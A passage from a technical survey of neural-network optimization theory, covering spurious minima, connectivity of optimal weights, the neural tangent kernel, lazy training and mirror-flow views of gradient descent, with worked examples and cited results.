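With one neuron, the minimum is an isolated point, and every way out first goes uphill. With two neurons, the minima form an arc. We can shrink one neuron and enlarge the other, keeping $w_1^2+w_2^2=0.5$, until the first neuron is zero. The objective stays at 2.375 all the way. But at the end of the arc, the zero neuron can become active at the input $1$. If we set both of its weights to $\epsilon$, the objective becomes

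$$2.375-1.5\,\epsilon^2+\tfrac12\epsilon^4,$$

which falls until $\epsilon^2=1.5$ and reaches the global optimum of 1.25 there. Gradient descent does not find this route on its own, because the gradient is zero along the whole arc.

### The zero-neuron test

Haeffele and Vidal prove that a local minimum is global if one of its neurons has only zero weights. For the squared loss, the dual problem gives a short proof. Let $F$ be the network's training outputs and $r=y-F$ its errors.

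A small change to the weights can turn the zero neuron into any small neuron. At a local minimum this change cannot lower the objective, so by the earlier rule for adding neurons, $|r\cdot\max(0,Xw)|\le\beta$ for every $w$ of length 1. This is the dual constraint, so $r\cdot y-\tfrac12\|r\|^2$ is a lower bound on the objective of every network.

Scaling an existing neuron slightly up or down doesn't lower the objective either, so its penalty must equal the inner product of $r$ with its outputs. Adding this up over all neurons gives a total penalty of $r\cdot F=r\cdot y-\|r\|^2$. The objective is therefore $\tfrac12\|r\|^2+r\cdot y-\|r\|^2$, which equals the lower bound.

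This gives a test of whether any local minimum is globally optimal. If the network is still at a local minimum after a zero neuron is appended, the original network is globally optimal. At the bad minimum in the example, the errors are 0.5 at $-1$ and 2 at $1$. A new neuron of length 1 that is active at $1$ gives $|r\cdot\max(0,Xw)|=2$, which exceeds $\beta=0.5$, so the test fails. At the optimum, both errors are 0.5 and the test passes.

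In general, the test requires searching for the best neuron to add, which is hard. Wang and colleagues instead check the convex program's optimality conditions one activation pattern at a time. This takes polynomial time in the number of examples if the rank of the data is fixed, but otherwise there may be far too many patterns to check. For the parallel deep networks that Haeffele and Vidal also cover, the test requires adding a whole subnetwork instead of a single neuron.

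### Spurious minima and spurious valleys

*Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (2018) defines a spurious valley as a connected component of a sublevel set (the set of all weights whose objective is at most some value) that contains no global minimum. The objective rises somewhere along every path from a spurious valley to a global minimum. With two or more neurons, the example has spurious local minima but no spurious valleys.

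Haeffele and Vidal prove that a two-layer network with one output has no spurious valleys if it has more neurons than the number of training examples, $n$. At a local minimum where all neurons are nonzero, we can rescale the neurons without changing the network's outputs until one is zero, as we did when removing neurons from an optimal measure. The penalty stays constant because each neuron's penalty equals the inner product of its outputs with the same vector $r$. Once a neuron is zero, either the minimum is global or we can follow a path that decreases the objective.

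The paper turns the proof into a procedure that alternates between descending to a local minimum and freeing or appending a zero neuron. This procedure never needs more than $n+1$ neurons. The paper cautions, however, that many algorithms guarantee only a critical point, and that checking whether such a point is a local minimum can be hard.

Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*, strengthen the result by showing that with at least $n+1$ neurons, a path that never goes uphill leads from any weights to any global minimum we choose. But they also write that all local minima are global at this width, and Wang and colleagues say something similar about sufficiently wide networks. The example contradicts both statements, because with two data points and three neurons, $w_j=-\sqrt{1/6}$ and $\alpha_j=\sqrt{1/6}$ is a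 spurious local minimum. The absence of spurious valleys rules out only strict spurious local minima, where every other nearby point has a higher objective.

### Stationary points as optima of smaller convex programs

Wang and colleagues also describe the points where training can stop. At a kink of the objective there is no gradient, so they use Clarke stationary points, where some weighted average of the gradients at nearby smooth points is zero. Under standard conditions, the limit points of SGD are of this kind. Wang and colleagues prove that every Clarke stationary point corresponds to a global optimum of a convex program that contains only the activation patterns present in the network. (Their patterns also record the inputs at which a neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero.)

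In the example, the two useful patterns can each be present or absent, so a stationary point can have only four objective values:

| Neurons active at | Objective |
|---|---|
| neither input | 2.5 |
| $-1$ only | 2.375 |
| $1$ only | 1.375 |
| both, through separate neurons | 1.25 |

At a stationary point, the network already makes the best use of the patterns it has, so it can be suboptimal only if a pattern is missing. Kim and colleagues add that the inner weight vectors at stationary points can have only finitely many directions.

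This suggests why extra width helped SGD in Pilanci and Ergen's experiments, even above the critical width. Suppose that in the example each neuron starts with $|w_j|=|\alpha_j|$ and random signs, and that we take infinitely small gradient steps. Neither weight of a neuron then ever changes sign, and neurons with negative outer weights shrink to zero. Training reaches the optimum exactly when each input has at least one active neuron with a positive outer weight at the start. The probability of failure is

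$$2\left(\tfrac34\right)^m-\left(\tfrac12\right)^m,$$

or 87.5% for two neurons, 11% for ten and 0.6% for twenty. Two neurons are enough to represent the optimum, but not to make it likely that training finds it.

### How much width weight decay requires

Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, do this kind of count for general data. They divide weight space into regions in which every neuron has a fixed activation pattern and a fixed sign of its outer weight. If the width is at least of order $\min(n^d,2^n)$, up to a logarithmic factor, almost all non-empty regions contain a global minimum and no spurious local minima. The proof uses a coupon-collector argument, in which a network with randomly chosen patterns has to be this wide to include enough copies of every pattern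 that an optimal network uses.

Boursier and colleagues cite a result by Karhadkar and colleagues that, without weight decay, a width of order $n/d$ is enough to make regions with bad minima rare. For 1,000 examples with ten inputs, that is about 100 neurons instead of $10^{30}$. A penalty on squared weights is convex, but here it makes the landscape harder to optimize, because few of the many networks that fit the data do so with the smallest possible weights.

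Some data, such as orthogonal training inputs, do require exponential width. If the penalty is not too strong, the optimal function for these inputs needs one neuron that is active on all examples with positive targets and another that is active on all examples with negative targets. Let $n^*$ be the number of positive targets or the number of negative targets, whichever is larger. Boursier and colleagues prove that at most a fraction $m2^{-n^*}$ of the regions have a global minimum inside them or on their boundary. With 20 positive targets, 20 negative targets and 1,000 neurons, that is at most 0.1%. A neuron's pattern never changes during training on such data, so gradient descent with tiny steps misses the global optimum with probability at least 99.9%, whatever the scale of the initial weights.

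A network that misses the optimum may still fit the data, with somewhat larger weights than necessary. Boursier and colleagues do not establish how much larger. Their count also treats all regions equally, although some are much bigger than others. When they drew initial weights from a Gaussian instead, the landscape sometimes looked more favourable at moderate widths.

Training can fail even when the landscape is favourable. For a family of data sets with at least three input dimensions, Boursier and colleagues prove that training a network of two or more neurons from very small initial weights usually ends at a function that a single neuron can compute. This function nearly fits the data, but some network with two distinct neurons has a lower objective. The endpoint is usually a saddle, because neurons that have shrunk to zero could still lower the objective.

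### Spurious minima with unlimited data

The thresholds above depend on the number of examples, so they give no guarantee for the average loss over a continuous distribution of inputs. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, study this case with Gaussian inputs. The targets are the sum of $k$ ReLU neurons whose inner weight vectors are orthogonal unit vectors. A second network, also a sum of ReLU neurons, learns to reproduce these targets with no weight decay and all outer weights fixed at 1.

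A computer-assisted proof shows that spurious local minima exist for every $k$ from 6 to 20. Gradient descent first runs until it almost stops at a point with a clearly positive loss. Arithmetic that avoids rounding errors then confirms that the gradient there is tiny and that all eigenvalues of the Hessian are well above zero. Together with a bound on the third derivatives, this guarantees a true local minimum within $2\cdot10^{-6}$ of that point. Because the loss curves upwards in every direction, these minima also lie in spurious valleys.

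Gradient descent often ended at spurious local minima. Safran and Shamir ran it 1,000 times for each combination of trained and target network sizes up to 20, and the probability of getting stuck appeared to rise towards 1 as both networks grew. Adding one extra neuron to the trained network made spurious minima much rarer, and with two or more they found none. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) explains part of this by proving that adding one or two neurons turns several infinite families of symmetric spurious minima into saddles.

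### When the set of optimal weights becomes connected

Kim and colleagues describe how the set of globally optimal weights changes with width in two-layer ReLU networks trained with weight decay and a strictly convex loss. Let $m^*$ be the critical width, and let $M^*$ be the largest number of neurons in an optimal network whose neurons have linearly independent outputs on the training data.

| Width | Globally optimal weights |
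|---|---|
| $m^*$ | Finitely many isolated points |
| $m^*+1$ or more | Paths join at least some of them |
| $M^*$ | Disconnected, with at least one isolated point |
| $M^*+1$ or more | No isolated points, and a path from each optimum to all its reorderings |
| $\min(m^*+M^*,\,n+1)$ or more | Connected |

In the two-point example, $m^*=M^*=2$. With two neurons there are two isolated optima, which differ only in the order of the neurons. A third neuron provides an empty slot, which lets us swap the other two gradually. We transfer the first neuron into the empty slot, the second into the first's old slot, and then the first into the second's old slot. Each transfer splits a neuron into two proportional parts, which changes neither the outputs nor the penalty.

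Connected optima can compute different functions. Kim and colleagues give an example with inputs $\pm\sqrt3$, both targets equal to 1, $\beta=0.1$ and penalised thresholds. One neuron can produce the constant function 0.95. Two neurons can produce a V-shaped function with a flat bottom, which has the same outputs on the data and the same penalty but equals 0.475 at $x=0$. No path of optimal weights connects these functions in a network with two neurons, but such a path exists with three.

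Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, derive all the optimal weights explicitly for one-dimensional inputs without thresholds. In the two-point example they are the weights with

$$\sum_{w_j>0}w_j^2=1.5, \qquad \sum_{w_j<0}w_j^2=0.5, \qquad \alpha_j=|w_j|.$$

When the optimum requires both patterns, the solution set becomes connected at three neurons, with or without weight decay. With $m$ neurons, its dimension is $2m-2$ without weight decay and $m-2$ with it. For 100 neurons, these dimensions are 198 and 98, in a weight space of dimension 200.

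The analysis also covers networks that divide the output by a factor that grows with the width. A given output then incurs a larger penalty, and if the penalty strength doesn't shrink fast enough as the width grows, the zero network becomes the only optimum. In the example, dividing the output by $m$ has this effect once $\beta m\ge2$. In experiments on yacht data, SGD collapsed to zero as predicted. Adam did not, even with the same penalty in its objective, so knowing the global optimum was not enough to predict where Adam would end up.

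### Connected, star-shaped and convex sets

A set is connected, in the sense used here, if every two of its points are joined by a path, straight or curved, that stays inside the set. It is star-shaped if at least one of its points, called a centre, can be joined to every other point in the set by a straight segment that stays inside the set. It is convex if every point is a centre. A ring is connected but not star-shaped, and a solid five-pointed star is star-shaped but not convex.

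With weight decay and a strictly convex loss, the set of optimal networks is never star-shaped if it has more than one member, even when it is connected. All optimal networks have the same training outputs and hence the same loss, so they must also have the same penalty and lie on a sphere around the origin. A straight segment between two points on a sphere runs through its interior, so no point in between is optimal. At width 2, the example has two isolated optima. If we ignore the order of the neurons, they become a single point, which is trivially a convex set. At width 3, the set is connected but consists of curves.

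### The perceptron with a negative margin

Without weight decay, we can ask the same questions about the version space in weight space. For the ordinary perceptron it is convex. Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, study a simple variant that is not. The $N$ weights form a vector $W$ of length $\sqrt N$, and each random Gaussian input $\xi$ imposes the condition

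$$W\cdot\xi\ge\kappa\sqrt N$$

with a negative margin $\kappa$. The condition removes a cap that covers less than half of the sphere (about 31% of it for $\kappa=-0.5$ and large $N$). Since the weights must stay on the sphere, the shortest arc between two points replaces the straight segment in the definitions of star-shaped and convex.

Two solutions on opposite sides of a removed cap show why convexity fails. The midpoint of the straight segment between them satisfies the condition but lies inside the sphere. Stretching it back to length $\sqrt N$ makes a negative $W\cdot\xi$ more negative, possibly too negative. If both solutions satisfy every condition with a larger margin $k<0$, and $q=W_1\cdot W_2/N$ measures their similarity, the stretched midpoint is still a solution whenever

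$$k\ge\kappa\sqrt{\frac{1+q}2}.$$

Annesi and colleagues find that for large $N$ this is also the exact threshold for typical pairs of solutions with margin $k$. For averages of ever larger groups of solutions, $\sqrt q$ replaces the square root in the threshold, which makes the requirement stricter. Solutions that meet this stricter requirement form a large region that is convex in the sense of arcs.

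Typical solutions only just satisfy some of the conditions, so the arc between two of them passes through weights that violate some. But solutions with a large enough margin are joined by valid arcs to almost all typical solutions. With $\kappa=-0.5$ and as many conditions as weights, a margin of about $-0.17$ is enough. In this sense the solution set is star-shaped, with the high-margin solutions as its centres. The result comes from the replica method of statistical physics, is supported by simulations, and describes typical solutions rather than all solutions.

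As the number of conditions per weight grows, solutions lose their connection to the high-margin ones, at a point that depends on the algorithm. In the simulations, solutions from the classic perceptron algorithm lost it first, followed by typical solutions and then by those from SGD with the cross-entropy loss. When there were few conditions, independent SGD runs ended inside the large convex region. The solutions a training algorithm finds can therefore form a much simpler set than the full solution set.

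### Aligning deep networks by reordering neurons

For deep networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. The straight segment between two independently trained networks usually crosses a region of high loss (a barrier), although curved paths of low loss can often connect them. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that the order of the neurons causes the barrier, and that if both networks are wide enough and trained with SGD, some reordering of one network's neurons would remove it.

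The two-point data show that the restriction to SGD solutions and wide networks is necessary. Without weight decay, two networks of three neurons with $\alpha_j=|w_j|$ can both fit the targets 1 and 2 exactly, one by splitting the output at $-1$ equally between two neurons and the other by splitting the output at $1$. Every way of matching their neurons pairs at least one that is active at $-1$ with one that is active at $1$. Averaging the weights under the best matching gives a network with outputs of about 0.73 and 1.58 and a loss of 0.12. In wide networks with random initial weights, mismatched neurons should be a smaller share of the total.

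Entezari and colleagues had mainly indirect evidence, because their search for good reorderings had limited success. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced faster matching methods. One of them reorders neurons layer by layer to make the two sets of weights as similar as possible. This removed the barrier between independently trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, but only when the networks were much wider than usual. The paper also gives a counterexample in which no reordering removes the barrier.

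Even if every pair of networks could be aligned by reordering their neurons, the solution set might still not be convex. For convexity, each network's neurons need a single order that works with all the other networks, and the loss must be low at averages of any number of networks. Sharma and colleagues (2024) distinguish several such conditions in *Simultaneous Linear Connectivity of Neural Networks Modulo Permutation*.

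Sonthalia, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) propose a weaker conjecture in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* It requires only that one network, the star model, have a low-loss line segment to every other SGD solution after neurons are reordered. They train such a model by lowering the loss along segments to a collection of trained networks, then test it on networks outside the collection. The barriers between the star model and these new networks were lower than those between ordinary pairs. That supports the conjecture for the networks they tested, but a finite sample cannot establish it for all solutions, and low barriers are weaker evidence than no barriers would be.

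For transformers, reordering neurons is not enough to remove the barriers between trained networks. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) also allow other weight changes that preserve the function, such as rotations of the internal features. They then found line segments with low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 language models. The original conjecture was therefore too narrow about which symmetries matter, and a barrier that remains after reordering does not prove that two networks are fundamentally different.

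## Gradient descent seen in function space: fixed kernels and mirror flow

The shape of the loss in weight space doesn't determine which solution training reaches. We can find out whether the loss's convexity in the outputs influences training by following the outputs as gradient descent changes the weights. The calculation is simplest for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

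### How the outputs move

Let $W$ be the list of all weights, $f$ the list of outputs on the training inputs and $\ell(f)$ the loss, without weight decay for now. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $J^\top\nabla\ell(f)$, so

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -J^\top\nabla\ell(f), \qquad \frac{df}{dt} = J\,\frac{dW}{dt} = -K(W)\,\nabla\ell(f), \qquad K = JJ^\top.$$

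If $K$ were the identity, the outputs would follow ordinary gradient flow on a convex function. In general, the entry of $K$ for two examples measures how much a training step on one moves the output on the other. The loss falls at the rate $\nabla\ell^\top K\,\nabla\ell \ge 0$, so it never increases, but any stronger guarantee depends on how $K$ behaves during training.

**Constant $K$.** Suppose $K$ is constant and positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive), and let $f^*$ minimise $\ell$. By convexity, the quantity $\tfrac12(f-f^*)^\top K^{-1}(f-f^*)$ falls at a rate of at least $\ell(f)-\ell(f^*)$. It can't become negative, and the loss never rises, so

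$$\ell(f(t)) - \ell(f^*) \;\le\; \frac{(f(0)-f^*)^\top K^{-1}(f(0)-f^*)}{2t}.$$

For the squared loss, the errors at time $t$ are $f(t)-y = e^{-Kt}(f(0)-y)$, so the component along each eigenvector of $K$ decays at a rate equal to that eigenvector's eigenvalue. Suppose two similar inputs give a kernel with 1 on the diagonal and 0.99 off it. The eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01, so the network learns the average of the two targets 199 times as fast as their difference.

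If $K$ changes during training but stays positive definite, training can stop only where $\nabla\ell(f)=0$, which for the squared loss means a perfect fit. If the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ never falls below some $\lambda>0$, the squared loss shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. Without such a bound, training may go on forever without fitting the data. For example, the model $f=\arctan(w)$ has $K=1/(1+w^2)^2$, which is always positive, but its output stays below $\pi/2$, so with target 2 the loss never falls below 0.09.

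When $K$ is singular, training can get stuck even though $\ell$ is convex. This happens if $\nabla\ell(f)$ is an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue zero. In the example with inputs $-1$ and $1$, $K$ is diagonal, and its entry for each input is the sum of $w_j^2+\alpha_j^2$ over the neurons active there. If every neuron is active only at $-1$, the entry for the input $1$ is zero, and the output at $1$ never changes. $K$ is also singular whenever there are fewer weights than outputs to fit, because its rank is at most the number of weights.

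### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named the kernel $K$ and showed that it becomes constant in very wide networks. They start from standard normal weights and divide each layer's weighted sums by the square root of the number of incoming signals. For a two-layer network $f(x)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j\alpha_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x)$, ignoring constant factors, the kernel is

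$$K(x,x') = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Big[\phi(w_j\cdot x)\,\phi(w_j\cdot x') + \alpha_j^2\,\phi'(w_j\cdot x)\,\phi'(w_j\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'\Big].$$

The part without $\alpha_j$ comes from training the outer weights and equals the covariance from the Gaussian-process limit. The rest comes from training the inner weights. Like that covariance, the whole average converges to a fixed value as $m$ grows.

The kernel also stays close to its limit during training. The derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is of order $1/\sqrt m$, so each weight moves by about that much, and each term of the kernel's average barely changes. The output can still change by an amount that doesn't shrink with the width, because each of the $m$ neurons contributes a change of order $1/m$. In the two-point example with ReLUs, the limiting kernel is the identity matrix, so both errors shrink like $e^{-t}$.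 At finite width, $K$ is singular if all inner weights start with the same sign.

Jacot and colleagues prove the limit for any fixed depth and training time, for smooth activation functions with bounded second derivatives. They also show that the limiting kernel is positive definite for distinct inputs of length 1 if the activation function is not a polynomial and the neurons have thresholds. For a convex loss, the limiting flow then converges to a global minimum. According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), the wide network's predictions converge uniformly to those of the kernel method, including on inputs outside the training set, and its generalisation error converges to that of the kernel method.

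Proofs for finite networks can require very large widths. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (Zheng, Wang and Yang, 2026) compares several of these proofs. For ordinary fully connected networks trained on $n$ examples, a proof by Du and colleagues requires a width of order $n^4$ times a factor exponential in the depth. With 1,000 examples, $n^4$ alone is $10^{12}$. A later result by Chen and colleagues requires a width of only a power of $\log n$, but assumes the data satisfy a margin condition.

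### Lazy training and its cost

In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the network stays close to its linearisation. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argue in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that the cause is the scale of the model rather than its width. For example, the one-weight model $f=c(w^2-1)$, starting at $w=1$ with target 2, fits when $w^2=1+2/c$. By then the tangent kernel $K=4c^2w^2$ has grown by a factor of $1+2/c$. With $c=1$, the weight rises to 1.73 and $K$ triples, whereas with $c=100$ the weight moves by 1% and $K$ by 2%.

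For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues show that training is lazy if, at initialisation,

$$\|f-y\|\;\frac{\|D^2f\|}{\|Df\|^2}\;\ll\;1,$$

where $Df$ and $D^2f$ are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. In the example, the left-hand side is $1/c$. If a two-layer network multiplies the sum over its $m$ neurons by $s(m)$, the left-hand side is on average at most of order $1/\sqrt m+1/(m\,s(m))$. With $s(m)=1/\sqrt m$ it vanishes as the network widens. With $s(m)=1/m$ the bound doesn't vanish, and the neurons can keep moving substantially even at infinite width.

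Chizat and colleagues prove that lazy training converges exponentially fast to a global minimum if the loss is strongly convex, $K$ is positive definite at the start and the scale is large enough. If there are fewer weights than outputs, lazy training converges to a local minimum that need not be global.

The price of this guarantee is that the features stay almost as they were at random initialisation. In an experiment with 100 inputs, where three neurons generated the targets, larger initial weights made training lazier and the test error higher. Chizat and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with their outputs multiplied by $10^7$, which made them behave linearly:

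| Network | Test accuracy, standard | Test accuracy, lazy | Training accuracy, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| Wide ResNet | 91.0% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

Fixed features account for only part of these differences. The lazy networks didn't fit their training data, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to very small eigenvalues of the kernel. Other methods with fixed features reached 82% to 84%, still below the standard networks.

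### A product of two weights

A model can also change its features during training and still follow a convex problem. The simplest case is the product $\theta=aw$ with a convex loss $L(\theta)$. Gradient flow on the two weights is

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-w\,L'(\theta), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=-a\,L'(\theta).$$

The derivatives of $a^2$ and $w^2$ are both $-2aw\,L'(\theta)$, so the difference $\delta=a^2-w^2$ never changes. The product rule gives $d\theta/dt=-(a^2+w^2)L'(\theta)$, and since $(a^2+w^2)^2=(a^2-w^2)^2+4a^2w^2$,

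$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sqrt{4\theta^2+\delta^2}\;L'(\theta).$$

The equation now depends on the weights only through the constant $\delta$. If $|\delta|$ is large, the square root hardly varies, and $\theta$ follows ordinary gradient flow at a higher speed, which is the lazy case. With $\delta=10$, the square root rises only from 10 to 10.8 as $\theta$ goes from 0 to 2. With $\delta=0.01$, it grows 400-fold over the same range, so $\theta$ moves slowly near zero and then accelerates.

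The equation also shows that gradient flow can converge to the saddle at $a=w=0$ only if $\delta=0$. If $\delta\ne0$, the factor is never zero, so $\theta$ can stop only where $L'(\theta)=0$, which is a global minimum. An example with $\delta=0$ is the flow from $a=1$, $w=-1$ with target 2, which converges to the saddle because $\theta$ rises towards zero but never crosses it.

Weights that give the same starting function can have different values of $\delta$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ both have the product 1, but $\delta$ is 0 for the first and about 100 for the second. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) rescales the weights of ReLU networks, without changing the function, so that training resembles gradient descent on the lifted variables. The best balance between layers depends on the network. *Get rich quick* (2024) finds that linear networks learn features quickly only if all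 layers learn at similar speeds, whereas nonlinear networks can benefit when earlier layers learn faster.

### Mirror flow

The equation for $\theta$ is an example of mirror flow. For a strictly convex function $R$, called the potential, mirror flow on $L$ is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\nabla R(\theta)=-\nabla L(\theta), \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\big(\nabla^2R(\theta)\big)^{-1}\nabla L(\theta).$$

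The gradient of $R$ must also become infinite at any boundary of the domain of $R$. Ordinary gradient flow has $R=\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$, and a constant kernel corresponds to $R=\tfrac12f^\top K^{-1}f$. For the product of two weights with $\delta>0$, $R''=1/\sqrt{4\theta^2+\delta^2}$, so $R'=\tfrac12\operatorname{arcsinh}(2\theta/\delta)$ up to a constant.

The convergence proof for constant $K$ carries over. Define the Bregman divergence $D_R(u,v)=R(u)-R(v)-\nabla R(v)\cdot(u-v)$, which measures how far $u$ is from $v$. If $L$ is convex with a minimiser $\theta^*$ in the domain of $R$, then

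$$L(\theta(t))-L(\theta^*)\le\frac{D_R(\theta^*,\theta(0))}{t}.$$

Mirror flow also determines which solution training reaches when many fit the data. Suppose the model's outputs are linear in $\theta$, the loss depends only on these outputs, and the flow converges to a perfect fit. Then the total change in $\nabla R(\theta)$ is a linear combination of the training inputs, which is the optimality condition for minimising $D_R(\theta,\theta(0))$ among all perfect fits.

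Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, work this out for linear regression with coefficients $\theta_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$, where every $u_i$ and $v_i$ starts at $\alpha$. Writing each difference of squares as $(u_i+v_i)(u_i-v_i)$ turns it into a product of two weights with $\delta=4\alpha^2$. The solution has the smallest $\ell_2$ norm in the limit of large $\alpha$ and the smallest $\ell_1$ norm in the limit of small $\alpha$. With a single training input $(1,2)$ and target 2, the coefficients are:

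| Initial scale $\alpha$ | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha\to\infty$ (smallest $\ell_2$ norm) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |
| $\alpha\to0$ (smallest $\ell_1$ norm) | 0 | 1 |

This difference can determine whether the model generalises. If only $r$ of $d$ coefficients are nonzero, the $\ell_1$ solution needs on the order of $r\log d$ random examples, while the $\ell_2$ solution needs on the order of $d$.

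But reaching the $\ell_1$ limit can require extremely small initial weights. Woodworth and colleagues prove that a polynomially large $\alpha$ is enough to approximate the $\ell_2$ solution, whereas their bound for the $\ell_1$ solution requires an exponentially small $\alpha$. For example, changing the input to $(1,1.1)$ and the target to 1.1 leaves the $\ell_1$ solution at $(0,1)$. With $\alpha=0.01$, gradient flow ends at about $(0.32,0.71)$, even though the $\ell_1$ norm is within 3% of its minimum. Lowering the first coefficient to 0.01 requires $\alpha\approx10^{-11}$.

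### When gradient flow is a mirror flow

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, give a general condition. Let $\theta=G(W)$, with coordinates $G_1,\ldots,G_d$. Apart from some technical conditions, gradient flow on $W$ makes $\theta$ follow a mirror flow if the Jacobian of $G$ has rank $d$ everywhere and

$$\nabla^2G_i\,\nabla G_j=\nabla^2G_j\,\nabla G_i \quad\text{for all } i,j.$$

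This is the commuting condition, which means that moving the weights along $\nabla G_i$ and then along $\nabla G_j$ leads to the same place as moving in the opposite order. The weights then depend only on the accumulated gradient of $L$. The potential $R$ depends on $G$ and the initial weights but not on the loss. The condition holds if each coordinate of $\theta$ has its own weights, as in the regression of Woodworth and colleagues.

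The mirror flow description already fails for one linear neuron with two inputs. Let $\theta=(aw_1,aw_2)$, starting at $a=1$ and $w_1=w_2=0$. If gradient flow runs on the loss $-\theta_1$ for one unit of time and then on $-\theta_2$ for another, it ends at $\theta\approx(2.80,4.32)$. In the opposite order, it ends at $\theta\approx(4.32,2.80)$. In a mirror flow, $\nabla R$ would change by $(1,1)$ in both cases, and since $R$ is strictly convex, both orders would have to end at the same $\theta$. So no single potential works for all losses if the loss can change during training.

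The order matters because both coordinates share the weight $a$. On inputs where a ReLU neuron is active, its outer weight likewise multiplies all its inner weights, so ordinary networks fail the condition. Li and colleagues also rule out a mirror flow for matrix factorisation $UU^\top$ in general. They cite an example in which gradient flow seems to lead to the matrix of lowest rank rather than the one with the smallest nuclear norm.

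Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, ask for less, namely that the kernel depend only on the lifted variables and the initial weights. The neuron with two inputs meets this requirement. With $z=aw$ and $\delta=a^2-\|w\|^2$,

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=-\Big(a^2I+\frac{zz^\top}{a^2}\Big)\nabla L(z), \qquad a^2=\frac{\delta+\sqrt{\delta^2+4\|z\|^2}}{2}.$$

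This is a Riemannian gradient flow, meaning steepest descent where the measure of distance varies from point to point. Marcotte and colleagues prove that ReLU networks of any depth can be described this way, at least locally, when no weight starts at zero. In this description, the lifted variables are products of weights along paths through the network.

Their proof relies on conserved quantities like $\delta$. For each ReLU neuron without a threshold, the sum of its squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights stays constant. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that this confines training to a lower-dimensional set of weights. In the two-point example, a neuron that starts with $|w_j|>|\alpha_j|$ cannot reach $w_j=0$, so it stays active at the same input.

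A Riemannian description alone doesn't guarantee convergence to a global minimum. The loss is convex along straight lines in the lifted variables, but the possible values of these variables may not form a convex set. For a neuron with several outputs, for instance, these values are matrices of rank at most 1.

### Weight decay and sign descent

Explicit regularisation changes the potential during training. In the model that multiplies two weights, adding the penalty $\tfrac\lambda2(a^2+w^2)$ to the loss adds the terms $-\lambda a$ and $-\lambda w$ to the equations. The difference $\delta$ then decays as $\delta(t)=\delta(0)e^{-2\lambda t}$ instead of staying constant. Weight decay therefore shrinks $\theta$ and moves the geometry from the $\ell_2$ type towards the $\ell_1$ type. With $\lambda=0.1$, $\delta$ falls from 1 to 0.018 in 20 units of time and stays at that value if we then switch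 weight decay off.

Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, prove a general version in which the potential depends on the total weight decay so far. They tested the lasting effect by fine-tuning a vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs and switching weight decay off halfway. Validation accuracy could be more than 1% higher than with constant weight decay at similar sparsity. The commuting condition doesn't strictly hold for transformers, so the theory motivates this experiment but doesn't fully explain it.

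The dynamics also depend on the optimiser. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) uses sign descent, which depends only on the sign of each derivative, as a simplified model of Adam. For the product of two weights, sign descent conserves $|a|-|w|$, whereas gradient flow conserves $a^2-w^2$. If $|a|-|w|$ is zero, $\theta$ moves at speed $2\sqrt{|\theta|}$ under sign descent, compared with $2|\theta|\,|L'(\theta)|$ under gradient flow with $\delta=0$. With target 2, gradient flow takes 3.6 units of time to reach 1 from $\theta=10^{-6}$ and 7.1 from $10^{-12}$. Sign descent takes about 1 unit in both cases, so starting close to the saddle hardly slows it down.

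In exchange, we lose the simple description of which solution training selects. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), a study of small-batch noise, recovers one for a smoothed version of sign descent. It constructs a potential for the smoothed dynamics and uses it to identify the solution.

### Descent on the surface of realisable functions

Zheng and colleagues change the algorithm so that the kernel's small eigenvalues no longer slow training down. Their method is a Gauss–Newton flow, which multiplies the gradient by $(J^\top J)^{-1}$. The outputs then follow

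$$\frac{df}{dt}=-P\,\nabla\ell(f), \qquad P=J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top.$$

The matrix $P$ projects onto the directions in which the network can change its outputs, so all its eigenvalues are 0 or 1. The flow is steepest descent on the realisable set, viewed as a curved surface in function space.

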